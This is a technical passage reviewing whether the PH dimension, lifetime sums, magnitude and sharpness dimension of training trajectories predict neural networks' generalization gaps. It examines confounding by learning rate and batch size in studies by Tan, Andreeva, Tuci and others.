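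The loss-based dimension requires the loss of every recorded network on every training example, which is 300 million values for 5,000 steps on MNIST. Using a random 40 percent of the examples gave almost the same dimension. The researchers also tested ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, using 5 percent of the examples. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was strong among networks that fitted their training data well, but the other networks did not follow the same pattern.

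Dupuis and colleagues warn that on regression problems the trajectory can become geometrically trivial if training continues too long, so they stopped training while the losses were still changing. The correlations were also weaker at the highest learning rates and smallest batch sizes. They suspect that an accurate estimate requires more points when the trajectory is noisier.

The grouped coefficient holds one training setting fixed while the other varies, so the varying setting can still affect both the dimension and the gap. If the gap changed steadily with the learning rate, the learning rate alone could score 0.5. If it changed steadily with both settings, the ratio of learning rate to batch size could score 1. The correlations in the table therefore do not show that either dimension adds information beyond these two settings. Tan and colleagues later tested for such added information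 using partial correlations.

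## Testing the trajectory dimension: training settings, bad starts and network width

Tan and colleagues repeated much of Dupuis and colleagues' study to check whether the PH dimension still predicts the generalization gap after controlling for learning rate and batch size. They also tested it on networks with deliberately bad starting weights and on networks of different widths.

### Repeating the grid

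They used the same grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes as Dupuis and colleagues, and again recorded 5,000 iterations after convergence. The fully connected networks had 10 random seeds per combination, giving 360 runs for each network and task, while AlexNet had 36 runs. For comparison, they also recorded three simpler quantities: the Euclidean norm of the final weights, the average length of the last 5,000 steps, and the learning rate divided by the batch size.

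The table shows Spearman's correlation between each quantity and the generalization gap.

| Network and task | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Step length | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | −0.69 | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | −0.43 | −0.67 | −0.87 | −0.53 | −0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.90 | 0.20 | −0.93 |
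| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.76 | 0.85 | −0.92 | 0.49 | −0.96 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | 0.74 | −0.98 |

On the image tasks, the learning rate divided by the batch size ranked the networks better than either dimension did, although it can be calculated before training starts. On AlexNet, the Euclidean dimension did about as well as it had for Dupuis and colleagues, who reported a correlation of 0.86. The loss-based dimension's correlation on AlexNet fell from 0.93, the highest in the original study, to −0.31, and the reason is unclear.

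The AlexNet figures also show how closely the Euclidean dimension follows the training settings. If two quantities have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The generalization gap has a correlation of a = 0.85 with the dimension and b = −0.98 with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so the correlation between the dimension and the ratio must be between about −0.94 and −0.74. A measure this strongly correlated with the ratio would also correlate with the gap, even if the measure had no effect on generalization.

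For the five-layer network on house prices, Dupuis and colleagues found correlations of 0.77 and 0.87, whereas Tan and colleagues found −0.69 and −0.76. Because the sizes are similar, Tan and colleagues may have subtracted the test loss from the training loss instead of the reverse. If so, every house-price correlation in the table should change sign. If the signs are right, a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, contrary to the theory.

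### Three ways to allow for the training settings

Six made-up networks illustrate the methods. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Learning rate | Dimension of network A | Gap of network A | Dimension of network B | Gap of network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose the A networks use one batch size and the B networks another. Of the 15 pairs, the 12 with different learning rates agree, meaning that the network with the higher dimension also has the larger gap. The three pairs with the same learning rate disagree, so Kendall's τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

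The granulated Kendall coefficient of Jiang and colleagues is the grouped coefficient described earlier, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting. When only the learning rate varies, τ is 1 for both the A and the B networks, so the average for learning rate is 1. When only the batch size varies, τ is −1 at every learning rate, so the average for batch size is −1. The granulated coefficient is the mean of these two averages, 0. It is lower than the ordinary τ because the dimension ranks networks that differ only in batch size in the wrong order.

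The method is weaker here than in Jiang and colleagues' study because each setting counts for half the score instead of a seventh. The ratio of learning rate to batch size alone scored −0.94 on AlexNet. Tan and colleagues add that averaging can hide patterns, since the correlation between dimension and gap varied with batch size.

Partial correlation controls for the learning rate directly. It uses one straight line that predicts the dimension from the learning rate and another that predicts the gap. Suppose now that the A and B networks share a batch size and differ only in their random seed. At a learning rate of 0.01, the lines predict a dimension of 8.5 and a gap of 11.5. Network A is 0.5 above the line for dimension and 0.5 below the line for the gap, and network B is the reverse. The same happens at the other two rates, so the partial correlation is −1. Among networks with the same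 learning rate, a higher dimension goes with a smaller gap, even though the ordinary correlation is positive.

A straight-line fit on the learning rate removes only the linear part of its effect. If the dimension and the gap both fall steeply between the two lowest learning rates and then level off, their residuals still share that curve. The partial correlation can then be positive even if the dimension adds no information about the gap beyond what the learning rate provides.

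Conditional mutual information can also detect relations that do not follow a straight line. For the dimension X, the gap Y and the learning rate Z, it is

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log( p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) )

This is zero exactly when the dimension gives no information about the gap among networks with the same learning rate. To obtain a p-value, Tan and colleagues shuffled values among networks with similar learning rates (local permutations) and checked how often the shuffled data gave an equally high result.

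The test ignores the direction of a dependence, so it would detect one in the example above, where the dimension ranks networks with the same learning rate in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues found a real example in a measure built from the layers' largest singular values, which had a τ of −0.537 with the gap but the highest conditional mutual information of the main norm-based measures they compared.

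### What remains at a fixed learning rate

For each batch size, Tan and colleagues calculated the partial Spearman correlation between dimension and gap, controlling for the learning rate. The table summarises the results across the six batch sizes for each network and task, with significance defined as p < 0.05.

| Network and task | Distance | Range of partial correlations | Significant and positive | Significant and negative |
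|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, MNIST | Euclidean | −0.08 to 0.63 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | Loss-based | 0.10 to 0.46 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | Euclidean | 0.19 to 0.81 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | Loss-based | 0.30 to 0.82 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 layers, house prices | Euclidean | −0.41 to 0.10 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 layers, house prices | Loss-based | −0.67 to 0.06 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 layers, house prices | Euclidean | −0.35 to 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
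| 7 layers, house prices | Loss-based | −0.82 to 0.37 | 1 | 3 |

(The count of 5 includes a correlation of 0.259 for which the paper prints a p-value of 0.4582. This is probably a misprint for 0.0458, since a correlation of 0.256 in the same column has a p-value of 0.0486.)

On MNIST, the dimension kept some predictive value at small batch sizes but lost most of it at large ones. For the seven-layer network and Euclidean distance, the partial correlation fell from 0.81 at a batch size of 32 to 0.19 at 256. The conditional-independence test gave less support, with at most 4 of its 24 p-values on MNIST below 0.05. Where the partial correlation was 0.81, the p-value was 0.15. A curved effect of the learning rate could explain this disagreement. Each test also covers only about 60 networks, so it may have missed real dependence.

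On house prices, about 20 of the 24 tests found dependence, but most of the significant partial correlations were negative. At face value, this counts against the dimension, because it ranked networks with the same learning rate in the wrong order. But if Tan and colleagues did subtract the losses the other way round, these results would be among the best evidence for the loss-based dimension.

Even a dependence with the expected sign would not prove that the dimension affects generalization. For example, two runs with the same learning rate and batch size can take different numbers of steps to fit the training data, which could change both the dimension and the generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues conditioned on at most two settings at a time and describe the granulated coefficient as only a small step towards identifying causes.

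Even if the dimension and the generalization gap were independent at a fixed learning rate, the dimension could still affect the gap. Suppose a higher learning rate lowers the dimension, and a lower dimension reduces the gap. Holding the learning rate fixed then removes most of the variation in dimension that could have changed the gap. Much of the remaining variation may be error in estimating the dimension, which would weaken any correlation.

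Changing the dimension directly avoids this problem, and Birdal and colleagues attempted this by adding the dimension to the training loss. Jiang and colleagues point out that adding a measure to the loss can make the loss harder to minimise, and may have no visible benefit if ordinary training already keeps the measure low.

### The norm is confounded too

The weight norm correlated with the generalization gap more strongly than either dimension in all five settings, and the preprint's abstract presented this as a main finding. But larger norms were associated with smaller gaps, whereas a complexity measure is supposed to rise with the gap.

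The learning rate explains much of this on MNIST. For the five-layer network, the correlation between norm and gap was −0.90 over the whole grid. At a batch size of 32, however, the partial correlation controlling for learning rate was 0.78, so among networks with the same learning rate, larger weights went with larger gaps, as expected. At the three largest batch sizes, the partial correlation was close to zero.

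On house prices, the partial correlation was strongly negative at every batch size, from −0.71 to −0.93. The norm was therefore related to the gap with opposite signs in classification and regression, at least at small batch sizes. Reversing the house-price signs would make these partial correlations positive, but the ordinary correlations would then be positive for regression and negative for classification, so the norm is not a universal predictor in either case.

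The sign of the norm's coefficient also depends on which setting varies. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the coefficient was 0.330 when only depth changed, −0.170 when only width changed and −0.516 when only the dropout rate changed.

Tan and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings no longer mentions the norm. It lists confounding by the training settings as the first result, which fits the evidence better because the norm has the same confounding problem as the dimension.

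### Networks that first learned random labels

If only the starting weights differ between training runs, the learning rate cannot explain a difference in generalization. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) describe a way to produce such a difference. They made copies of each training image, blacked out some random pixels, gave each copy a random label and trained a network on the result. Then they trained the same network on the original images with their true labels.

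A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent fitted all its training data from both ordinary random weights and the bad start, but its test accuracy was 84.8 percent from the ordinary start and 56.0 percent from the bad one. Its weights moved by about 21 percent of their final norm from the bad start, compared with 95 percent from the ordinary start. Combining two standard techniques, randomly altering the training images and penalising large weights, almost eliminated the loss in test accuracy.

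Tan and colleagues similarly trained networks on random labels until the networks fitted them, then switched to the true labels. The table shows Spearman's correlation between dimension and gap separately for each kind of start.

| Network and data | Start | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random labels | −0.42 | −0.73 |
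| Convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | Random labels | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | Random labels | 0.59 | 0.55 |

After the bad start, both dimensions ranked the AlexNet networks in the wrong order, while on MNIST the order remained mostly right. The groups seem to have been very small, since the Kendall coefficients in the paper match those for ten networks. With ten networks, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only the 0.71 on MNIST and the −0.73 on AlexNet reach it.

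These correlations compare networks with the same kind of start, so they do not test whether badly started networks have a higher dimension than ordinary ones. Someone would need to know that to detect a bad minimum. Still, the measure is hard to use when the quality of the start is unknown, because it ranks networks correctly after one kind of start and incorrectly after another.

### Networks of different widths

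Tan and colleagues also varied the width of a small convolutional network whose four convolutional layers have c, 2c, 4c and 8c channels. As c increases, test accuracy in such networks can rise, dip and rise again, which is double descent measured by accuracy rather than error.

*Dropout Drops Double Descent* (2023) places the dip at the width where the network can only just fit its training data. Effectively only one model fits the data at that width, and it is very sensitive to noise. At larger widths many models fit the data, and training can find one that memorises wrong labels but still performs well on new data. The pattern is strongest when some training labels are wrong. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) found a milder version without wrong labels by varying the strength of regularisation instead of the width.

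Neither dimension correlated significantly with the accuracy gap as the width changed. Both dimensions followed test accuracy more closely and also appeared to show double descent. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and it comes from only two random seeds.

A network too narrow to fit its training data can have a smaller generalization gap than a wide one that does much better on new data. So a trajectory dimension that tracks test accuracy could be useful in practice without supporting the theorems, which concern the gap. Width is also another possible confounder, because it changes the number of weights and so the space the trajectory lies in.

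### Why the dimension might fail

Tan and colleagues could not identify a clear pattern behind the failures. They may occur because the experiments violate the theorems' assumptions. For example, the bounds require a bounded loss, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. Şimşekli and colleagues also assume that the weights start at zero, which is far from true of a network that has already memorised random labels. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) adds that the existing theory does not cover finite trajectories like those in the experiments.

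The theorems could also hold while the mutual-information term determines most of the gap. Starting from weights trained on random labels makes this more likely, because those weights already depend on the training images. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* estimates the stability parameter β, which replaces this term in its bounds. For an image transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, β was about 0.0002 and the largest gap along the trajectory was about 7 percentage points at the lower of two learning rates. At the higher rate, β was about 0.0005 and the largest gap was about 12 points. Dependence on the training data, as measured by β, was therefore higher where the gap was larger, but two learning rates are too few to show a general relation.

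The learning rate and batch size may also affect the sampled path and generalization separately. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that the random spread of the weights during training is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that higher learning rates and smaller batches also regularise more strongly, which would reduce the generalization gap. These settings alone could then produce the correlation between dimension and gap.

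But the dimension does not depend on scale, so to affect it the settings would have to change the shape of the path and not just its spread. The recorded steps also don't simply get longer as the learning rate rises. By the inequality used above, the correlation between the ratio of learning rate to batch size and the average step length on AlexNet must have been between −0.86 and −0.60, so networks trained with higher ratios tended to take shorter steps once they had fitted their data. Perhaps these networks had settled in flatter regions, where gradients are smaller.

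To match the earlier experiments, Tan and colleagues used a narrow range of learning rates and batch sizes, including unusual batch sizes such as 76 and 121. They kept the learning rate constant during training and did not use batch normalization. The results may therefore not apply to networks trained in the usual way. They suggest testing fractal dimensions defined for random samples, and multifractal models, which allow the dimension to vary along the path.

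### Follow-up studies

Researchers have continued to propose fractal measures without these controls. In *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, Florindo and Misturini (2026) fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the changes in a network's weights between consecutive epochs and use its tail index as the measure. They report Kendall coefficients of 0.680 on CIFAR-10, 0.672 on SVHN and 0.551 on MNIST. They describe these as the highest of the measures they compared, but their table has a coefficient of 0.676 for an existing measure on SVHN. All are overall coefficients, which don't separate a measure's predictive value from the effect of the training settings.

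Zhang and Louis argue that anyone who proposes a generalization measure should check whether small changes in training alter its behaviour. They found that changing the learning rate or the variant of stochastic gradient descent can reverse the path norm's trend with training set size, even though the network performs about equally well.

Birdal and Şimşekli, two of the researchers behind the original theory, have since reported failures of the PH dimension. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, they and their colleagues trained a three-layer network with 12,960 weights on MNIST, using five learning rates and five batch sizes. Neither the Euclidean nor the loss-based dimension captured the differences in generalization. On a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, the PH dimension of the last 5,000 training steps had the highest average granulated coefficient, but their proposed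 alternative, the sharpness dimension, had the highest ordinary τ. On the language model GPT-2, the PH dimension was useful in some settings but less consistent across optimizers than the sharpness dimension.

The sharpness dimension uses the average logarithms of the factors by which one training step stretches small differences between weight vectors, added in order from largest to smallest. Suppose four directions have values of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. The first three add up to 0.2, and including the fourth makes the total negative. The sharpness dimension is therefore 3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4.

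For plain gradient descent, the stretching factors are the singular values of I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Because this formula includes the learning rate, the sharpness dimension could correlate with the gap for the same reason that the ratio of learning rate to batch size does. The reported Kendall and granulated coefficients cannot rule this out. Checking for it would require calculating the same partial correlations for the sharpness dimension that Tan and colleagues calculated for the PH dimension.

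## Lifetime sums and magnitude of finite trajectories

The fractal bounds do not cover finite trajectories like those in the experiments. In *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024), Andreeva and colleagues proved bounds for two quantities previously used to estimate the fractal dimension, the weighted lifetime sum and the magnitude. Both are well defined for any finite set of points. The new bounds hold for every sample size and require only a bounded loss and a distance between points that limits how much their losses can differ.

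### The lifetime sum as a measure

The measure here is the lifetime sum E_α of the whole recorded trajectory, whereas the dimension estimate uses only how fast E_α grows with the number of sampled points. The bounds allow any α from 0 to 1, and the experiments use α = 1. E_0 is the number of edges in the minimum spanning tree, and E_1 is their total length. Networks that lie close together contribute short edges, so E_1 is small for a tightly clustered trajectory.

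Leroux and colleagues give the bound in this form, which holds with probability at least 1 − ζ:

largest gap ≤ 2B √(2 log(1 + K·E_α) / n) + 2B/√n + 3B √((I + log(1/ζ)) / (2n))

Here K = 2(2L√n/B)^α, n is the number of training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. For the loss-based distance, L is 1. The first term measures the complexity of the trajectory, and the second is the error from treating nearby networks as identical. The third contains the mutual-information term I. (The 2024 paper's version has no 1 inside the logarithm, so it breaks down when the tree is very short.)

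The spanning tree enters the bound because its length limits how many clearly different networks the trajectory contains. For α = 1, the argument has four steps:

1. Pick recorded networks one at a time, each more than δ away from all those already picked, until no more qualify. Every recorded network is then within δ of a picked one.
2. If there are N picked networks, any tree that joins them has N − 1 edges longer than δ, so its length is at least (N − 1)δ.
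3. A walk around the full minimum spanning tree crosses each edge twice and has length 2E_1. Skipping the networks that were not picked cannot lengthen the walk, so some tree joins the picked networks with a length of at most 2E_1.
4. Therefore N is at most 1 + 2E_1/δ. Setting δ = B/(2L√n) gives 1 + K·E_1.

Because E_1 appears inside a logarithm, it has little effect on the bound. With 50,000 examples and B = L = 1, doubling E_1 from 100 to 200 raises the first term from 4.27 to 4.40 percentage points.

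The bound is also weaker than the union bound described earlier, which only counts the recorded networks. For a trajectory of T networks, that bound is

largest gap ≤ B √((log T + I + log(1/ζ)) / (2n))

The last term of the lifetime-sum bound is the same expression with 9I + 9 log(1/ζ) in the numerator. At 95 percent probability, this term alone exceeds the whole union bound unless the trajectory has more than about 25 billion networks. For a trajectory of 5,000 steps, the theorem therefore gives no better guarantee than the union bound, whatever the trajectory's shape, and the support for E_1 as a predictor comes from experiments.

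### Magnitude and positive magnitude

Magnitude is the effective number of points in a set at a given scale s. To calculate it, give every point b a weight β(b) so that for each point a

Σ e^(−s·ρ(a, b)) β(b) = 1

The sum runs over all points b, including a itself, and ρ is the distance. The magnitude is the sum of the weights.

For two points at distance d, the weights are equal by symmetry, and each satisfies β(1 + e^(−sd)) = 1. The magnitude is therefore 2/(1 + e^(−sd)), which is 1.005 when sd is 0.01, 1.46 when sd is 1 and 1.99 when sd is 5. The pair counts as about one point when sd is small and about two when sd is large.

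Some weights can be negative in larger sets. Take the four corners of a square and its centre, with each corner at distance 1 from the centre, and let s be 0.5. Each corner has a weight of about 0.446 and the centre has −0.082, so the magnitude is about 1.70. Positive magnitude leaves out the negative weights and is about 1.78. Andreeva and colleagues introduced it because they could prove a generalization bound for it:

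largest gap ≤ (2/s) log PMag + sB²/n + 3B √((I + log(1/ζ)) / (2n))

PMag is the positive magnitude at scale Ls. With s = √n, the first two terms shrink roughly like 1/√n. The last term is the same as in the lifetime-sum bound, so this bound is also weaker than the one obtained by counting.

Andreeva and colleagues use both s = √n and s = 0.01 in their experiments. They suggest the small scale may work because positive magnitude tends to 1 as s shrinks, which could keep the bound finite. For the square, however, ordinary magnitude tends to 1 but positive magnitude tends to about 1.26, so the first term of the bound grows without limit. The theorem therefore does not explain any success at small scales.

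### Step length as a confounder

Multiplying all distances by a constant c leaves the same edges in the minimum spanning tree and makes each one c times as long. It follows that

E_α(cX) = c^α E_α(X)

Multiplying the distances by c does not change the estimated PH dimension. For magnitude, it has the same effect as changing the scale from s to cs.

E_1 therefore depends directly on how far the weights move, and with Euclidean distance it may measure little else. Joining each recorded network to the next one gives a spanning tree whose length is the total distance travelled, so E_1 is at most that distance. If the weights wander randomly in thousands of dimensions, each network's nearest neighbours are usually the ones just before and after it, and E_1 nearly equals the total distance.

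Step length in turn depends on the learning rate. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so its steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate. A study of E_1 should therefore include average step length as a baseline, as Tan and colleagues did for the PH dimension, and test whether E_1 adds predictive power beyond it.

With the loss-based distance, E_1 depends on how much the losses change rather than how far the weights move, but larger steps can still change the losses more.

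### Vision transformers and graph networks

Andreeva and colleagues tested the measures on three vision transformers (ViT, CaiT and Swin), each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested two graph neural networks, GraphSage and GatedGCN, on MNIST digits converted into graphs of image regions. For each model and data set, they started from trained weights with high training accuracy and trained for another 5,000 steps with six learning rates and six batch sizes, using Adam in most experiments. They measured test error every 100 steps and defined the generalization gap as the highest test error minus the final training error.

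The table shows Kendall's τ for three measures. The last two columns give the coefficient for E_1 when only the learning rate or only the batch size varies.

| Network and data | Distance | PH dimension | Positive magnitude, s = √n | E_1 | E_1, only learning rate varies | E_1, only batch size varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.95 | −0.31 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Loss-based | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
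| Swin, CIFAR-100 | Euclidean | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | Loss-based | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | Euclidean | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | Loss-based | −0.35 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | Euclidean | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | Loss-based | −0.06 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

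E_1 and positive magnitude both had a higher τ than the PH dimension in every row. A third distance, based on which training examples each network classifies correctly, gave similar results to the loss-based distance. On the graph networks, ordinary magnitude with the loss-based distance did better than positive magnitude (0.79 against 0.59 for GraphSage, and 0.88 against 0.84 for GatedGCN), although only positive magnitude is supported by a theorem.

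The advantage over the PH dimension could come from the trajectory's shape or its size, and size is a likely explanation in these experiments. All runs in a grid start from trained weights, so a higher learning rate can move a network further in the same number of steps. The measured gap uses the worst test error along the trajectory, which may also increase as the weights move further. If E_1 rises with the learning rate at every batch size, the learning rate alone would match E_1's scores in the second-to-last column.

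The last column is more informative because it holds the learning rate fixed. With Euclidean distance, E_1 tended to rank the ViT networks in the wrong order (−0.31). The other seven coefficients are positive, so E_1 is not just a proxy for the learning rate. But batch size can affect both E_1 and the gap, and a batch-size baseline might have scored just as well.

Andreeva and colleagues present these results as evidence against Tan and colleagues' doubts about fractal measures, but their main comparison covers only topological measures. It leaves out the average step length, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and the weight norm, the last of which Tan and colleagues had included. It also has no partial correlations.

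An approximation may also have made the Euclidean results less accurate. Storing 5,000 copies of a transformer's weights takes too much memory, so the researchers randomly projected them onto fewer dimensions, which should change each distance by at most about 5 percent. They mostly used 10 percent of the training data to compute the loss-based distance.

### A stability assumption instead of mutual information

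Nobody can calculate the mutual-information term for ordinary training, so none of these bounds gives a usable number. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025, revised 2026) replaces the term with the stability assumption mentioned earlier. If two training samples differ in J examples and the algorithm uses the same random choices on both, then for any rule that picks a network from the first trajectory, the second trajectory must contain a network with similar losses. On every possible example, the two networks' losses may differ by at most βJ, averaged over the random choices.

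Tuci and colleagues show that this assumption holds if every training step is stable in the usual sense and the loss is Lipschitz. For well-behaved convex problems, however, their bound on β grows with the square of the number of steps. They also prove stability for some non-convex problems if the learning rate falls quickly enough.

The bound divides the training sample into blocks of J examples. For a trajectory of T networks and a loss between 0 and 1, it implies that

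average largest gap ≤ 2√(2 log T / J) + 2Jβ

A larger J reduces the first term, because each block has more examples to average over, but increases the second. When β is small, the best J is proportional to β^(−2/3), which makes the bound proportional to β^(1/3). Tuci and colleagues also prove versions with E_α or positive magnitude in place of the count T. These versions require Euclidean distance, so they do not cover the loss-based distance, which gave the higher τ in three of the four comparisons above.

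To estimate β, Tuci and colleagues replaced 50 training examples, retrained the network and compared the two trajectories on 500 held-out examples, using five random seeds. They fine-tuned each network for 500 steps. The table gives the results for a batch size of 64, measured in classification errors. The last column shows the lowest value the formula can give for the same β.

| Network | Learning rate | Estimated β | Largest gap (%) | Published bound (%) | Lowest value of the formula (%) |
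|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.0001 | 0.00047 | 10.2 | 104.4 | 68 |
| ViT | 0.00001 | 0.00022 | 7.2 | 68.5 | 53 |
| GraphSage | 0.0001 | 0.00026 | 5.5 | 75.6 | 56 |
| GraphSage | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 4.6 | 47.8 | 35 |

The learning rates are those in the paper's table, but its text gives them as 0.00001 and 0.000001. The published bounds match values of J between 50 and 250, although larger values would have given lower bounds. Most of the published bounds are below 100 percent, and Tuci and colleagues describe them as meaningful guarantees.

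That description depends on the estimates of β, which seem too low. The assumption limits the difference on every example, but the estimates look like averages over the 500 held-out examples. When the loss is a classification error, two networks' losses on one image differ by either 0 or 1. Dividing the largest difference by the 50 replaced examples and averaging over five seeds therefore gives either 0 or at least 0.004, but every published estimate is below 0.0006. Two disagreements per 500 examples in every run would give an average of 0.00008, one of the published values. With β = 0.004, the formula would give at least 139 percent and so guarantee nothing.

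Even if the estimates are right, these numbers provide no evidence about topology. Tuci and colleagues used the number of training steps T instead of E_1 or positive magnitude because the topological versions would require estimating Lipschitz constants.

Tuci and colleagues examined E_1 in a second experiment, using four learning rates, four batch sizes and five sample sizes, with 5,000 further training steps. As the sample size increased, E_1 rose more steeply with the generalization gap. They consider this strong support for their theory, in which stability and topological complexity are multiplied. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap and doesn't predict how E_1 should vary with it. The correlations also weakened at larger sample sizes, especially for GraphSage. They suspect that training with more data had not come as close to a minimum.

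### Diffusion models

*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measures to networks that generate images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images, then creates new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The generalization gap here is the difference between the model's noise-removal loss on test images and its loss on training images.

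They trained the models with Adam on small collections of butterfly and flower photographs (702 and 1,020 training images) and on MNIST, varying the learning rate and batch size. They then recorded 5,000 further steps and used the loss-based distance. On the two photograph collections, E_1 and positive magnitude correlated very well with the gap. The average squared length of the gradient multiplied by the batch size, which requires no topology, also correlated very well with it.

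The paper lists the results of 16 flower runs, with four learning rates and four batch sizes. These are the Spearman correlations with the gap, calculated from that list:

| Quantity | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| E_1 | 0.95 |
| Positive magnitude, s = √n | 0.94 |
| Positive magnitude, s = 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Squared gradient × batch size | 0.86 |
| Learning rate / batch size | −0.97 |

The ratio of learning rate to batch size predicted the gap at least as well as any of the measured quantities, and it is known before training starts. Controlling for this ratio reduces the rank correlation between E_1 and the gap from 0.95 to about 0.32. With 16 runs, a partial correlation must reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The flower results therefore do not show that E_1 improves on predictions from the training settings alone, though a larger experiment might.

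At a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raised E_1 from 637 to 1,005, so step length does not explain these results. The losses must have become more sensitive to each change in the weights. Unlike a Euclidean distance, a loss-based distance can detect this.

The results on MNIST were less clear. E_1 was more weakly related to the gap, which Dupuis and colleagues link to differences in training loss, since some models had not converged. Positive magnitude with s = √n could not rank most runs against each other, because at that scale every recorded network counted as a separate point and the measure reached its maximum of 5,000. The smaller scale of 0.01 worked better. E_1 and the gradient measure also behaved very similarly, so the spanning tree may not be needed.

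### Comparison with sharpness-based measures

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) compares E_α with measures based on the second derivatives of the training loss. In the "edge of stability" regime, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives stays near 2 divided by the learning rate. Gradient descent then overshoots in the steepest direction, and the weights keep moving instead of settling.

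On the small three-layer network described earlier, E_α had only a weak positive correlation with the gap, whether it was computed with the Euclidean or the loss-based distance, and the sharpness dimension did better. On the five-layer network, E_α and the sharpness dimension had similar average granulated coefficients.

The researchers also tracked the measures while small two-layer networks learned addition modulo 97. They trained the networks on 40 percent of the pairs for 20,000 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, and examined 100 checkpoints. E_α correlated consistently with the gap across settings, and the sharpness dimension correlated about as well or better. The largest eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues were less reliable. These results compare checkpoints from one run, so they have the same weakness as the correlations for loop lifetimes.

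The largest test used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained from scratch on Wikipedia articles. The grid had five learning rates and five batch sizes for stochastic gradient descent, both with and without momentum. It had four learning rates, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay for AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. E_α was informative in some of these settings, but its correlations varied more between optimizers than those of the sharpness dimension. The largest eigenvalue had a strong negative correlation with the gap under AdamW, so the sharper of these networks tended to generalize better.

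This study does not include the weight norm among its measures either. The norm would have been an especially useful baseline for the AdamW runs, because weight decay directly shrinks the weights. Changing the strength of weight decay can therefore change the norm, the distances along the trajectory and the generalization gap together.
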